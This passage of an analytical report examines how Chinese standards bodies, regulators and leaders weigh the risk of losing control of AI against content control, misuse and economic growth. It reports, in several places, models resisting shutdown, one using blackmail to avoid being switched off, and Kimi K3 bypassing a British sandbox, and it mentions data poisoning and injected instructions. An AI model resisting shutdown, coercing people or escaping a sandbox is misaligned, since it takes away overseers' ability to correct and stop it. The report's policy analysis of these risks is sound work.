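Describing the fifth challenge, "technological hegemony", Wang said that some countries block supply chains and also produce misleading test reports on large models to discredit other countries' technology. Global Times gives no example. The accusation could do harm, because foreign laboratories are among the few that have published evidence of Chinese models overstepping. If officials treated the British finding about Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an attack on China's reputation, developers would have less reason to learn from it.

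### Illegal content, opinion, jobs and emotional dependence

The broadest social-stability item in 1.0, "information and content safety", covers false information, discrimination, privacy leaks and infringement. 1.0 says these may threaten people's lives and property, national security and "ideological security", which in Chinese official usage means the hold of the Party's doctrine on public belief. Illegal output also appears among the technical flaws. In 3.0, TC260 warns that attackers can insert instructions that lead a model to produce illegal information, and that bad training data can have the same effect. Chinese law determines what is illegal, so these technical items cover political speech as well as, for example, instructions for making drugs.

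Two items in 1.0 concern public opinion. "Cognitive warfare" means using information to change what a population believes. The item refers to fake news and automated social media accounts that acquire "agenda-setting power", for instance when a thousand such accounts repeat a complaint until it becomes a national topic. An "information cocoon" can form without an attacker, when a personalized service working as designed keeps showing people more of what they already like.

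The drafters want research on detecting AI-generated content to counter cognitive warfare. For cocoons, they want strict measures to stop AI systems from profiling users' identity, preferences and "personal mindset". The second measure would protect citizens from companies, so not everything under the heading of opinion counts as censorship.

Listing a technical risk may still serve a political purpose. TC260 lists data poisoning, the planting of false or malicious material in a model's training data, among the inherent risks. United Daily News' *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, described people flooding the web with material written so that AI systems will absorb and repeat it. The ministry's examples include invented products and fake reviews, but it listed political and ideological security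 first among the harms, warning that hostile foreign forces could use the method to spread political rumors and attack the Party and government. Data security came second, and public welfare, including bad advice about medicine and food, came last.

On employment, 1.0 remarked only vaguely that AI is changing traditional views on "employment, fertility, and education" and challenging the social order. By 2025 the drafters wrote plainly that labor is losing value as a factor of production and that demand for traditional labor will fall significantly. Wang repeated the point in September 2026. For the social order, the 1.0 table of countermeasures prescribes measures against discrimination and emergency controls for AI in key sectors, neither of which would help workers who lose their jobs.

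Version 2.0 also warns of more personal risks. People may become attached to human-like chatbots, and relying on AI may erode their capacity to learn and create independently. In version 3.0, TC260 extends these concerns to robots that provide company or care. It warns that users may mistake what the machine is or become emotionally dependent on it, and that the machine may manipulate them or overstep physical boundaries. Responsibility may also be unclear when someone is hurt. These concerns have little to do with ideology, and most could appear in a European consumer agency's report.

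### Counting the risks

A simple way to compare these dangers is to count each lettered item in the chapter on risks once, in the class where the drafters put it.

| Framework | Inherent | Application | Derivative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | 13 (50%) | 13 (50%) | No such class | 26 |
| 2.0 (2025) | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | "Nearly thirty" |
| 3.0 (2026) | 17 | At least 11 | Not counted | At least 28 |

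The total for 2.0 is from Sheehan and Singer. The count for 3.0 includes every inherent risk and the application risks of agents, robots and cyberattacks, but not later application risks or any derivative risk. Only 1.0 therefore has complete shares. The inherent share in 3.0 must be below 17 out of 28, or 61 percent. OhmyNews mentions six more subjects (illegal content that threatens ideology, cognitive warfare, information cocoons, cultural diversity, the gap between people with and without AI, and limits on carbon emissions). If each is a separate item, the inherent share falls to 17 out of 34, or half, as in 1.0.

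The next table regroups the 26 items of 1.0 by the main danger each one describes, because the classes do not show how much of a list is about misuse or loss of control.

| Main danger | Items in 1.0 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social stability | Content, information cocoons, cognitive warfare, social order | 4 | 15% |
| Misuse | Cyberattacks, crime, dual-use items | 3 | 12% |
| Loss of control | AI becoming uncontrollable | 1 | 4% |
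| Other | Technical faults, data, system security, supply and remaining harms | 18 | 69% |

The percentages depend on some arbitrary choices about how to classify items, so the four-to-one ratio of social stability to loss of control is not a reliable measure of how much TC260 cared about each. The item on fakes that deceive users and get past identity checks could count as misuse, and the items on harmful training data and on discrimination could count as social stability. Those three changes would raise misuse to 15 percent and social stability to 23 percent.

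The counts also depend on how the drafters divided the risks. Harmful training data and data poisoning are one item in 1.0 and two in 3.0, which partly explains why the number of data risks rose from four to seven. 3.0 also merges two items that were separate in 1.0, attacks that use misleading inputs and tampering with a model's weights. Neither change necessarily reflects more or less concern. Items also differ widely in scope. In 1.0, nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons together count as one item, as does badly labeled training data.

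The number of countermeasures listed for a risk does not show how much attention officials give it, because a short entry can mean that they have neglected the danger or that they have dealt with it elsewhere. The table at the end of 1.0 lists three technical measures for cognitive warfare and one for the uncontrollable-AI scenario. But it also lists only one for content safety, which China regulates more strictly than any other part of AI. That measure, protecting models from tampering so that their output stays reliable, is rather thin, perhaps because the drafters saw no need to write more on a subject that already had binding rules.

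Comparing totals between documents is even less useful. Jia and colleagues have no class for derivative risks, so they would have to classify unemployment differently from Framework 2.0. The binding rules are a better test of priority because they cost companies money.

### What the binding rules require

Four sets of rules matter most to a company that offers an AI service to the Chinese public.

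| Rules | Main duties of a provider | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (August 2023) | Prevent forbidden content, use lawful training data, pass a security assessment if the service can influence opinion | Absent |
| Basic security requirements (February 2024) | Screen training data and test the model's answers against 31 risks | One sentence of advice, without a test |
| Labeling rules (September 2025) | Mark AI-generated content visibly and in the file's hidden data | Absent |
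| Rules on human-like services (July 2026) | In the draft: remind users that they are talking to a machine, and step in when they become dependent or are in danger | Absent from the draft |

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services hold a provider responsible for its model's output as if the provider had published it. Content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to subvert state power, split the country or undermine social stability. The measures forbid violence, obscenity and discrimination too. When illegal content appears, the provider must stop and remove it, correct the model (for instance by training it further) and report the matter. The measures also cover some misuse, since they require providers to act against users who break the law with the service.

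The measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The exemption makes sense for controlling content, because a model can't spread rumors if nobody outside the organization can use it. But it also means that the measures, like the agent rules, don't cover loss of control inside the developer's own laboratory.

The basic security requirements turn the measures into a procedure. They are a TC260 technical document and not law, but companies use them to prepare for the assessment that the measures demand. The 2024 version groups its 31 risks as follows:

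- violations of core socialist values (8)
- discrimination (9)
- commercial violations, such as stealing trade secrets (5)
- infringement of other people's rights, including their privacy and health (7)
- failure to meet the needs of sensitive services, such as medical advice (2).

Discrimination has the most items, but the keyword requirements for filtering are a clearer sign of priority. The provider needs a list of at least 200 keywords for each risk in the political group and only 100 for each kind of discrimination. The provider must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for a test. At least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable.

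The same document contains the advice on deception, self-replication and self-modification that preceded Framework 1.0, and mentions malicious software and biological and chemical weapons alongside it. None of this is among the 31 risks, so there is no minimum number of test questions about it and no pass mark, and a company could meet every numerical requirement without checking whether its model can copy itself.

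The labeling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. An AI-generated video must carry a visible notice, and its metadata (hidden information stored with the file) must identify it as synthetic and name the provider. Platforms must check for these marks and warn users about content that appears synthetic. The rules help against fraud, rumors and cognitive warfare. They could also help investigators trace what a runaway system had published, but only if the system labeled its own output, and it would have strong reasons not to.

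The Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services followed in mid-July 2026, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a national engineering center for industrial control security. The draft that the CAC released for comment in December 2025 required companion chatbots to make clear that they were not people and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user spoke of suicide, a human employee had to take over the conversation. Providers also had to look for signs of emotional dependence and intervene. The duties in force may differ in detail from those in the draft.

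Framework 2.0 covered emotional dependence in September 2025, a draft regulation addressed it three months later, and binding rules applied within a year of the framework. Officials may well have been working on the rules already, so the framework did not necessarily cause them. By contrast, loss of control had been in the frameworks since 2024 without leading to a binding rule of its own. One reason is that some teenagers are already in distress, whereas no current AI competes with humanity for control. Another is that the CAC has long supervised what people see on their screens.

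Some of the work companies do to comply with these rules should also help them manage loss of control, because they learn to test models regularly, correct them after release and report failures. But the tests examine models' answers, so they may not detect loss of control, which shows in models' actions.

### Two meanings of "controllable"

Officials regularly say they want AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Some readers suspect that "controllable" here means controlled by the state and has little to do with whether an engineer can stop the machine. OhmyNews makes a strong version of this claim, arguing that the United States sees AI risk as technology escaping from humans, while China sees it as technology escaping the order of state and society.

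The frameworks contain support for this. The principles of 1.0 include safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests". According to OhmyNews, the appendix on trustworthy AI in 3.0 includes respect for state sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, neither of which concerns how a model behaves. Chinese industrial policy also uses the phrase 自主可控, "independent and controllable", for technology that does not rely on foreign suppliers, and the supply-chain items reflect the same concern. A heading in 3.0 calls for a "controllable" regulatory sandbox, a trial controlled by the regulator in which a company may test a product under relaxed rules.

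Other passages can only be about controlling machines. According to the box in Framework 3.0 on models that disabled their shutdown scripts, such behavior challenges AI's "operational controllability" and "interruptibility" (操作可控性、可中断性). Interruptibility is irrelevant to censorship. Framework 1.0 advises users in key sectors to audit the "controllability of AI systems" regularly, alongside its advice on human authorization and fallback methods. A hospital that can return to paper records when its diagnostic system fails is following the fallback advice, which has nothing to do with the Party's authority.

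In many places, "controllable" is too vague for its meaning to be settled. The preface to 3.0 uses the phrase "ensuring safety and controllability" (确保安全可控) without specifying who controls what. Under 1.0, developers should produce alignment algorithms so that "value and ethical risks are controllable". This refers to controlling risks, and the values could be honesty, socialism or both. CCTV News explained the technical measures in 3.0 as making risks visible and manageable, a description that could apply equally to industrial safety and censorship.

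Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun addressed both loss of control and misuse in one answer on 15 September 2026. Asked about American warnings of human extinction, he called for safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", ETV Bharat reports. He then described laws and rules to prevent people from abusing AI and to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable". A listener could take the second remark as continuing the first or as changing the subject.

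The claim that "controllable" means only state control is therefore wrong, at least for the frameworks. A weaker claim, that Chinese officials want people to control the machine and the state to supervise those people, is more convincing. It fits Sheehan and Singer's point that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. On this view, the state needs the engineers' kind of control because an order to a company is useless if the company cannot stop its own system.

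An AI system can be under human control and still break China's content rules or serve a criminal, and better shutdown mechanisms would not solve either problem. A chatbot that accurately answers a forbidden question about Chinese politics breaks the content rules even if its owner has complete control over it and can switch it off at any moment. An open model that a criminal has modified obeys its user perfectly, and neither its developer nor the police can stop it.

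The measures can be sorted by whether they would still be useful to a government that did not care what a model said about politics. Such a government would still have a use for emergency stops, narrow permissions and tests for deception, but not for keyword lists for core socialist values. Value alignment could fall into either group, because a developer might use the same training method to teach a model to accept correction from its operators or to avoid discussing the Party. If a model learns to avoid discussing the Party, that is no evidence that it will accept correction.

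## How much political weight loss of control carries

TC260 can include loss of control in a framework, but only the Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, can decide how much growth China should give up to prevent it. The most senior official statement so far is Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Eight months earlier, CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, had ranked loss of control from general AI below chatbots that leak data.

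### From one clause to Xi's speech

These are the main statements from above the level of standards. The last column is an interpretation.

| Date | Speaker or body | Wording | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN | People must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" | Loss of control, including autonomous weapons |
| July 2024 | Central Committee, Third Plenum | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 (set up a system for supervising AI anquan) | Risk in general |
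| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice premier | AI must not become a "Pandora's Box" | Risk in general, and rivalry between countries |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 (ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable) | Risk in general |
| July 2026 | Xi, middle of the speech | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 (ensure that AI is always under human control) | Human control, in a passage on all risks |
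| July 2026 | Xi, end of the speech | 防范失控 (forestall loss of control) | Loss of control, without a scenario |

The Third Plenum's clause is one item in a long list of reforms. The items around it cover disaster relief, industrial accidents, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity, while a separate section on culture and online content also mentions generative AI. The clause is therefore probably about more than censorship. But its only description of the danger is the word anquan ("safety" or "security"), which is much too broad to show that the Central Committee had losing control of AI in mind.

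At the April 2025 Politburo session, Xi spoke of unprecedented risks and challenges (前所未遇风险挑战). He wanted monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which would help against a model escaping human control, but just as much against a data leak or a wave of fake videos. The session was mainly about self-reliance and practical uses of AI.

Much of the April wording returned in Shanghai fifteen months later, including an almost identical sentence on laws, policies, application norms and ethics. The leadership evidently has standard wording for AI risk in general. The two remarks on control appear to be additions to it, so they are more interesting than the rest.

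China's national emergency response plan of February 2025 also lists AI safety among the hazards the country should prepare for, along with epidemics and cyberattacks. This involves officials whose job is to act fast, which would be necessary if a model were copying itself across a network. Later that year, a standards body issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines create procedures and institutions for responding but refer only briefly to frontier risks. They would presumably help an official much more with a leak than with a model that was copying itself.

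Xi's remark that AI should always be under human control sounds more dramatic alone than in context. He first asked countries to take seriously "inherent and secondary risks" of every type. He then called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to strengthen security, prevent abuse and malicious use, and keep AI under human control. Human control was the last of several aims for governance as a whole, though he listed it separately from misuse, so he presumably meant more than stopping criminals. In the next sentence he moved on to complain about countries that overstretch the idea of national security.

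Xi's clearer reference comes near the end, where he said in the Chinese text that the faster the technology develops, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control. He did not mention self-replication or power-seeking. Under Tsinghua CISS's broad definition of shikong, his remark would cover both an office agent that deletes the wrong files and an AI that competes with humanity.

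MIRI summarizes the speech as a warning that AI could escape human control. That is a fair inference, since calling for measures against something implies that it could happen, but Xi presented keeping AI under control as a task for governments and did not discuss the danger itself.

The oldest and most explicit statement in the table is Zhang Jun's. He told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI must not turn into a "runaway wild horse", and MIRI quotes him asking for assurance that "risks beyond human control do not occur". In 2026, Xi compared AI to a 千里马, a fine steed that should gallop both fast and steadily. Both men were concerned about control, but Xi clearly wanted speed as well.

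The central government has been more specific about misuse. In November 2025 the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". AI Safety in China considers it the first policy document directly from the central government to point out this danger. No central government statement describes a loss-of-control scenario in similar detail.

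### CAICT's medium-low priority

CAICT published two long reports on AI safety within about two months, and they are easy to confuse. The ranking comes from a 58-page report released on 24 November 2025. The other, published in January 2026 but labeled as the 2025 report, contains no such ranking.

In the November report, CAICT proposes setting governance priorities by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. AI Safety in China lists the resulting levels.

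| Priority | Type of risk | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | Risks already visible in current systems (no example given) | Severe and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Fairly mild, but likely, with mature technology |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology |
| Low | Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage, or threats of limited scope | Little present danger |

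Likelihood and maturity are closely related, because an immature technology is unlikely to cause a disaster next year. A scheme that counts both therefore lowers the priority of a distant danger twice. Multiplying severity by probability could reverse the ranking. If a leak had a 90 percent chance of harming 10,000 people, and a runaway AI had a one in 10,000 chance of harming all 1.4 billion people in China, the expected number of victims would be 9,000 for the leak and 140,000 for the runaway AI. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that the ranking depends heavily on how CAICT combines its variables.

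Weng, the Central Party School doctoral student who uses Chernobyl as a metaphor for an AI disaster, goes to the other extreme. He wants designers to treat an AI escaping human control as certain rather than improbable. The most important AI systems would then have a physical cut-off that works independently of the software. This avoids the need to agree on a probability, but it gives a government no way to choose between two disasters when it can't prepare for both.

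The medium-low ranking covers only artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most fields, and CAICT still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for that danger. Agents that exceed their permissions today would rank higher on the same criteria. The report also appeared eight months before the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which might lead a careful official to raise the estimate of likelihood.

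The January report also acknowledges loss of control but treats it as a distant concern. CAICT writes that global attention has shifted from broad risks to the safety problems that hold back industry. But it also cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in seven of 100 trials, and another in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84 percent of trials to avoid being switched off. In the closing pages, CAICT discusses future AI that is no longer just a tool and may surpass human intelligence. It considers it hugely uncertain whether such a system would act in humanity's core interests.

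CAICT does not make policy for the CAC, and an institute that works mainly for industry may well be inclined to put industry's problems first. But its ranking is the most direct evidence available of how a Chinese government body weighs loss of control against other risks, because CAICT had to put some risks above others rather than just list them all, as a speech can.

### Three days in September 2026

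In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies called for slower frontier AI development, and Chinese officials and newspapers responded. Their responses seem contradictory at first, although most came within three days.

On Sunday 13 September, a Global Times editorial called Anthropic's proposals a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. On Monday, a China Daily editorial described the calls by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared their plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list. The same day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would serve nobody's interests, Channel NewsAsia reports.

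On Tuesday Guo took a different tone, calling on countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat. His wording closely follows the end of Xi's July speech, including the demand for well-judged regulation just before the line on safeguards. He was probably repeating an approved position rather than changing his mind overnight.

The Chinese side's positions on the two days are also consistent in substance, because it accepted the danger of losing control of AI while rejecting the Americans' remedy and distrusting their motives. Even the Global Times editorial argued that excluding China from AI innovation would increase that danger worldwide.

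The suspicion was mutual. ETV Bharat reports that Donald Trump dismissed the warnings as a scam and claimed that China would benefit from efforts to restrict AI. Each side could argue that a slowdown would help the other, which makes it hard for either to accept one, however seriously its officials take the danger.

China's security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote on Sunday that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. He was presumably thinking of hackers and foreign intelligence services, which would make this a warning about misuse rather than loss of control. His ministry has far more influence than TC260, so an urgent fear of American models controlled by Americans may count for more in Beijing than a distant fear of any model that no one controls.

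### The dialogue with the United States

The two governments had already agreed on one narrow form of human control. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The agreement limits what governments may delegate to AI, but it doesn't address the risk of an AI system taking control without authorization.

Talks on AI in general took longer. Xi and Trump met in South Korea around the time of the APEC summit in autumn 2025, their first in-person meeting of Trump's second term. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* judged afterwards that engagement on AI was possible. China and the United States launched an AI dialogue in May 2026, and Chinese experts were "cautiously optimistic" about it, according to the same publication.

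The talks gained a more practical purpose after the Xi–Trump summit in Washington in September. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the latter the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The American name suggests talks about systems that could outwit people, while the Chinese name could also cover topics such as export controls, though the difference may be trivial.

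The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it had taken place by early December. The latest firm information is from October, when Concordia AI was still discussing what would come next. It is also unclear whether the two sides have agreed on how serious an incident must be before one has to tell the other.

A working channel would be better evidence of concern than any number of speeches, because using it is politically difficult. If a Chinese model escaped from a laboratory, Beijing would have to admit this to its main rival, with little prospect of public credit. A channel that nobody has used shows only that both governments were willing to announce one.

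### The case that concern is rising to the center

Observers have put all this together in three main ways. The most hopeful is that loss of control is becoming a central concern of the Chinese leadership. The argument needs three premises:

1. Senior leaders have taken up a danger that scientists and a standards committee raised first.
2. Leaders' words direct the work of the officials below them.
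3. Those officials have begun to act on this danger in particular.

MIRI comes closest to this view, since it collects Chinese statements as evidence of a desire to coordinate on AI. Wang Yingchun, who saw a "major leap" in Framework 2.0 towards keeping AI under human control, holds a similar view. Sheehan and Singer agree only partly, because they find growing concern but expect political content to keep ranking first.

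The first premise is mostly true, although Zhang Jun's 2023 remarks show that diplomats were discussing the danger before TC260 was. Five of the twelve entries in MIRI's collection also concern scholars or their institutions, and Zeng Yi appears in four of those five. The second premise is strong, since monitoring, early warning and emergency response went from the Politburo to Framework 3.0 in less than a year and a half. The third is only partly true, because the new rules on agents deal with small oversteps and do not cover models still in the laboratory.

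Even if all three premises hold, concern about loss of control could be rising without being central. It could grow for years from near zero and still be overridden whenever it conflicts with economic growth. The World Internet Conference of November 2025 is an example. Its expert committee published a report, co-led by Zeng, that proposed suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of dangerous models in an emergency. The CAC organizes the conference, but AI Safety in China reports that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety.

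This view would be much harder to defend if the mandatory standard on agents included no test for deception or unauthorized access to resources, because that standard is regulators' first real chance to turn the leaders' statements into binding requirements.

### The case that it is recognized but secondary

On a more modest interpretation, officials accept that the danger is real and severe but believe it is some way off, and they regard slow growth or dependence on foreign technology as more pressing. If so, they will prepare for loss of control only when doing so requires little sacrifice.

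CAICT's ranking matches the first two of these beliefs almost exactly. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment study of China's AI safety network, Singer and colleagues apply the third to AI safety as a whole, which they describe as a potential policy priority "though secondary to accelerating economic growth". Channel NewsAsia finds that policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable. It quotes Brian Tse of Concordia AI, who thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

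The point about growth is well supported. Framework 3.0 calls innovation the first priority. Of the four observations Xi made in Shanghai, the first was about openness and innovation and the second about risk. He said in Chinese that China gives development and security equal weight (发展和安全并重), but the official English replaces this phrase with "great emphasis on safety and security", which makes him sound slightly more cautious. The conference was mostly about industry. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026) describes thousands of visitors, many drawn to the humanoid robots.

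Officials' belief that the danger is distant is the weakest part of their position. TC260 wrote in the preface to Framework 3.0 that AI is already speeding up its own development, and models have already got around their restrictions. The 2026 rules suggest that officials keep this belief by treating agents as an urgent problem and general AI as a remote one. That separation makes sense only if an uncontrollable AI would be very different from an agent that oversteps its limits, but it might just be a more capable version of that agent.

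The clearest evidence against this interpretation would be a Chinese authority stopping a commercially valuable model mainly because people might lose control of it. The interpretation would also be wrong if officials left loss of control out of the next framework and the next round of speeches, since they would then hardly be recognizing the risk.

### The case that it is mainly diplomacy

The most skeptical interpretation is that Chinese leaders talk about loss of control because doing so is useful abroad. Few people openly defend this view, but Fortune (2026) gives it some support by presenting the Shanghai speech mainly as an argument about who should govern AI. In that report, Xi objects to any single nation dominating AI and to the "overstretching" of national security, at a time when American-led restrictions keep advanced technology from China.

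The first premise, that leaders raise the subject mostly in front of foreigners, is fair. Zhang Jun spoke about it at the UN, Ding Xuexiang at Davos, Xi at an international conference and Guo to the foreign press.

A second reason to doubt that the warnings are sincere is that they support things China wants anyway. A danger that no country can handle alone is a good argument for global governance through the UN and the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai. It also helps China argue that a safety agreement without China would be worthless. But the warnings could still be sincere, because a country that really feared loss of control would want international rules too.

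Only the third premise, that little happens within China, is wrong. The Third Plenum decision and the Politburo session gave instructions to Chinese officials. The CAC published commentaries about human survival in Chinese on its website, and the May 2026 policy on agents is addressed to Chinese developers. According to AI Safety in China, an expert at a leading national-security think tank also warned in 2025 of humans losing control of AI, alongside the danger of great powers misjudging each other.

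The strongest evidence against the skeptics would be a step that is hard for China to take and brings it no praise, such as an official report on an accident involving a Chinese model. The skeptics' case would grow stronger if mentions of loss of control rose before each summit and then declined without any new domestic rules.

### Duties, money, tests and delays

These interpretations lead to different expectations about what the Chinese state will do when safety requires sacrifices. If loss of control is a central concern, the state would probably impose legal duties and compulsory tests, spend money on safety, and be willing to hold back a model. If it is a secondary concern, the state would probably adopt the less demanding measures first. If the statements are purely diplomatic, it would probably adopt almost none of them.

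#### Binding duties

China imposes detailed content duties on AI service providers but no binding duty aimed specifically at loss of control. A general AI law could change this. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer, and at the end of 2025 AI Safety in China did not consider it an urgent priority for lawmakers. In August 2026 the foreign ministry said research on broader legislation was speeding up, which is a modest sign of progress.

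Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed the most relevant provision, a "safety valve" that would explicitly empower the State Council to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Unlike the rules on agents, it would cover models that are never released. Zhou admits that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether a comprehensive law is needed. On this test, loss of control is secondary today, though the mandatory agent standard could begin to raise its priority.

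#### Money

The State Council has published no figure for spending on loss of control, so the evidence here is limited. In Shanghai, Xi announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, centers for AI applications with six international groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, but no money or program for preventing loss of control. He was speaking to a foreign audience, however, and domestic research funds may be allocated differently. Weng's article acknowledges a major national grant, but it is for research on national-security law in general.

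This test slightly favors the skeptics, because the promises were about development and friendship abroad. But it is weak evidence, since a government can spend a lot on safety research without announcing it in a keynote.

#### Testing before release

Some AI services must already pass a security assessment before they open to the public, but it mostly covers the content their models produce. In an interview that ChinAI quotes, the jurist Zhang Linghan said that frontier AI regulation does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. She said it relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

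Tests for deception and loss of control are therefore largely voluntary. CAICT invites companies to register for its evaluations and issues certificates to them. An industry alliance that works with CAICT also has safety commitments, which cover research on frontier safety. CAICT reports that 22 companies have signed and that 18 disclosed their practices in July 2025. These efforts go beyond what would be necessary for diplomacy alone, but a company with a worrying model can choose not to take part.

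According to AI Safety in China, CAICT noted in its November report that foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic law, policy and values. The compulsory assessment already exists, so the government could fairly easily add loss of control to it if that were a central concern.

#### Willingness to delay a model

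The Chinese authorities have shown that they can make companies wait. In 2023, developers held back their chatbots for months while the CAC completed its rules on generative AI, then released several major products after the rules took effect that August, according to Channel NewsAsia. The delay hurt them commercially, since ChatGPT was already attracting users elsewhere. But the rules were mainly about content, so the episode shows what the state will do about a risk it considers a top priority.

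Nothing comparable has happened over loss of control, as far as is publicly known. The closest cases in 2026 were decisions by companies. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages and Moonshot restricted Kimi's cyber offense abilities, according to Concordia AI, and Tencent placed similar restrictions on Hy4. Moonshot and Tencent were mainly guarding against hackers, and planned export controls gave companies another reason for caution.

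This test is a little unfair to Beijing, because a regulator can't hold back a dangerous model that nobody has built. Eric Xu of Huawei doubts that Chinese developers have come close enough to feel the risks. Still, Kimi K3 bypassed a British sandbox in August 2026, and the Chinese authorities have announced no investigation or restriction in response.

On present evidence, loss of control is a recognized but secondary concern. The domestic instructions and the rules on agents are hard to explain if the concern is only diplomatic. But those who argue that it is central have not yet given an example of the state putting control ahead of a product. The concern seems to be rising, most visibly in what leaders say and in the new rules for agents.
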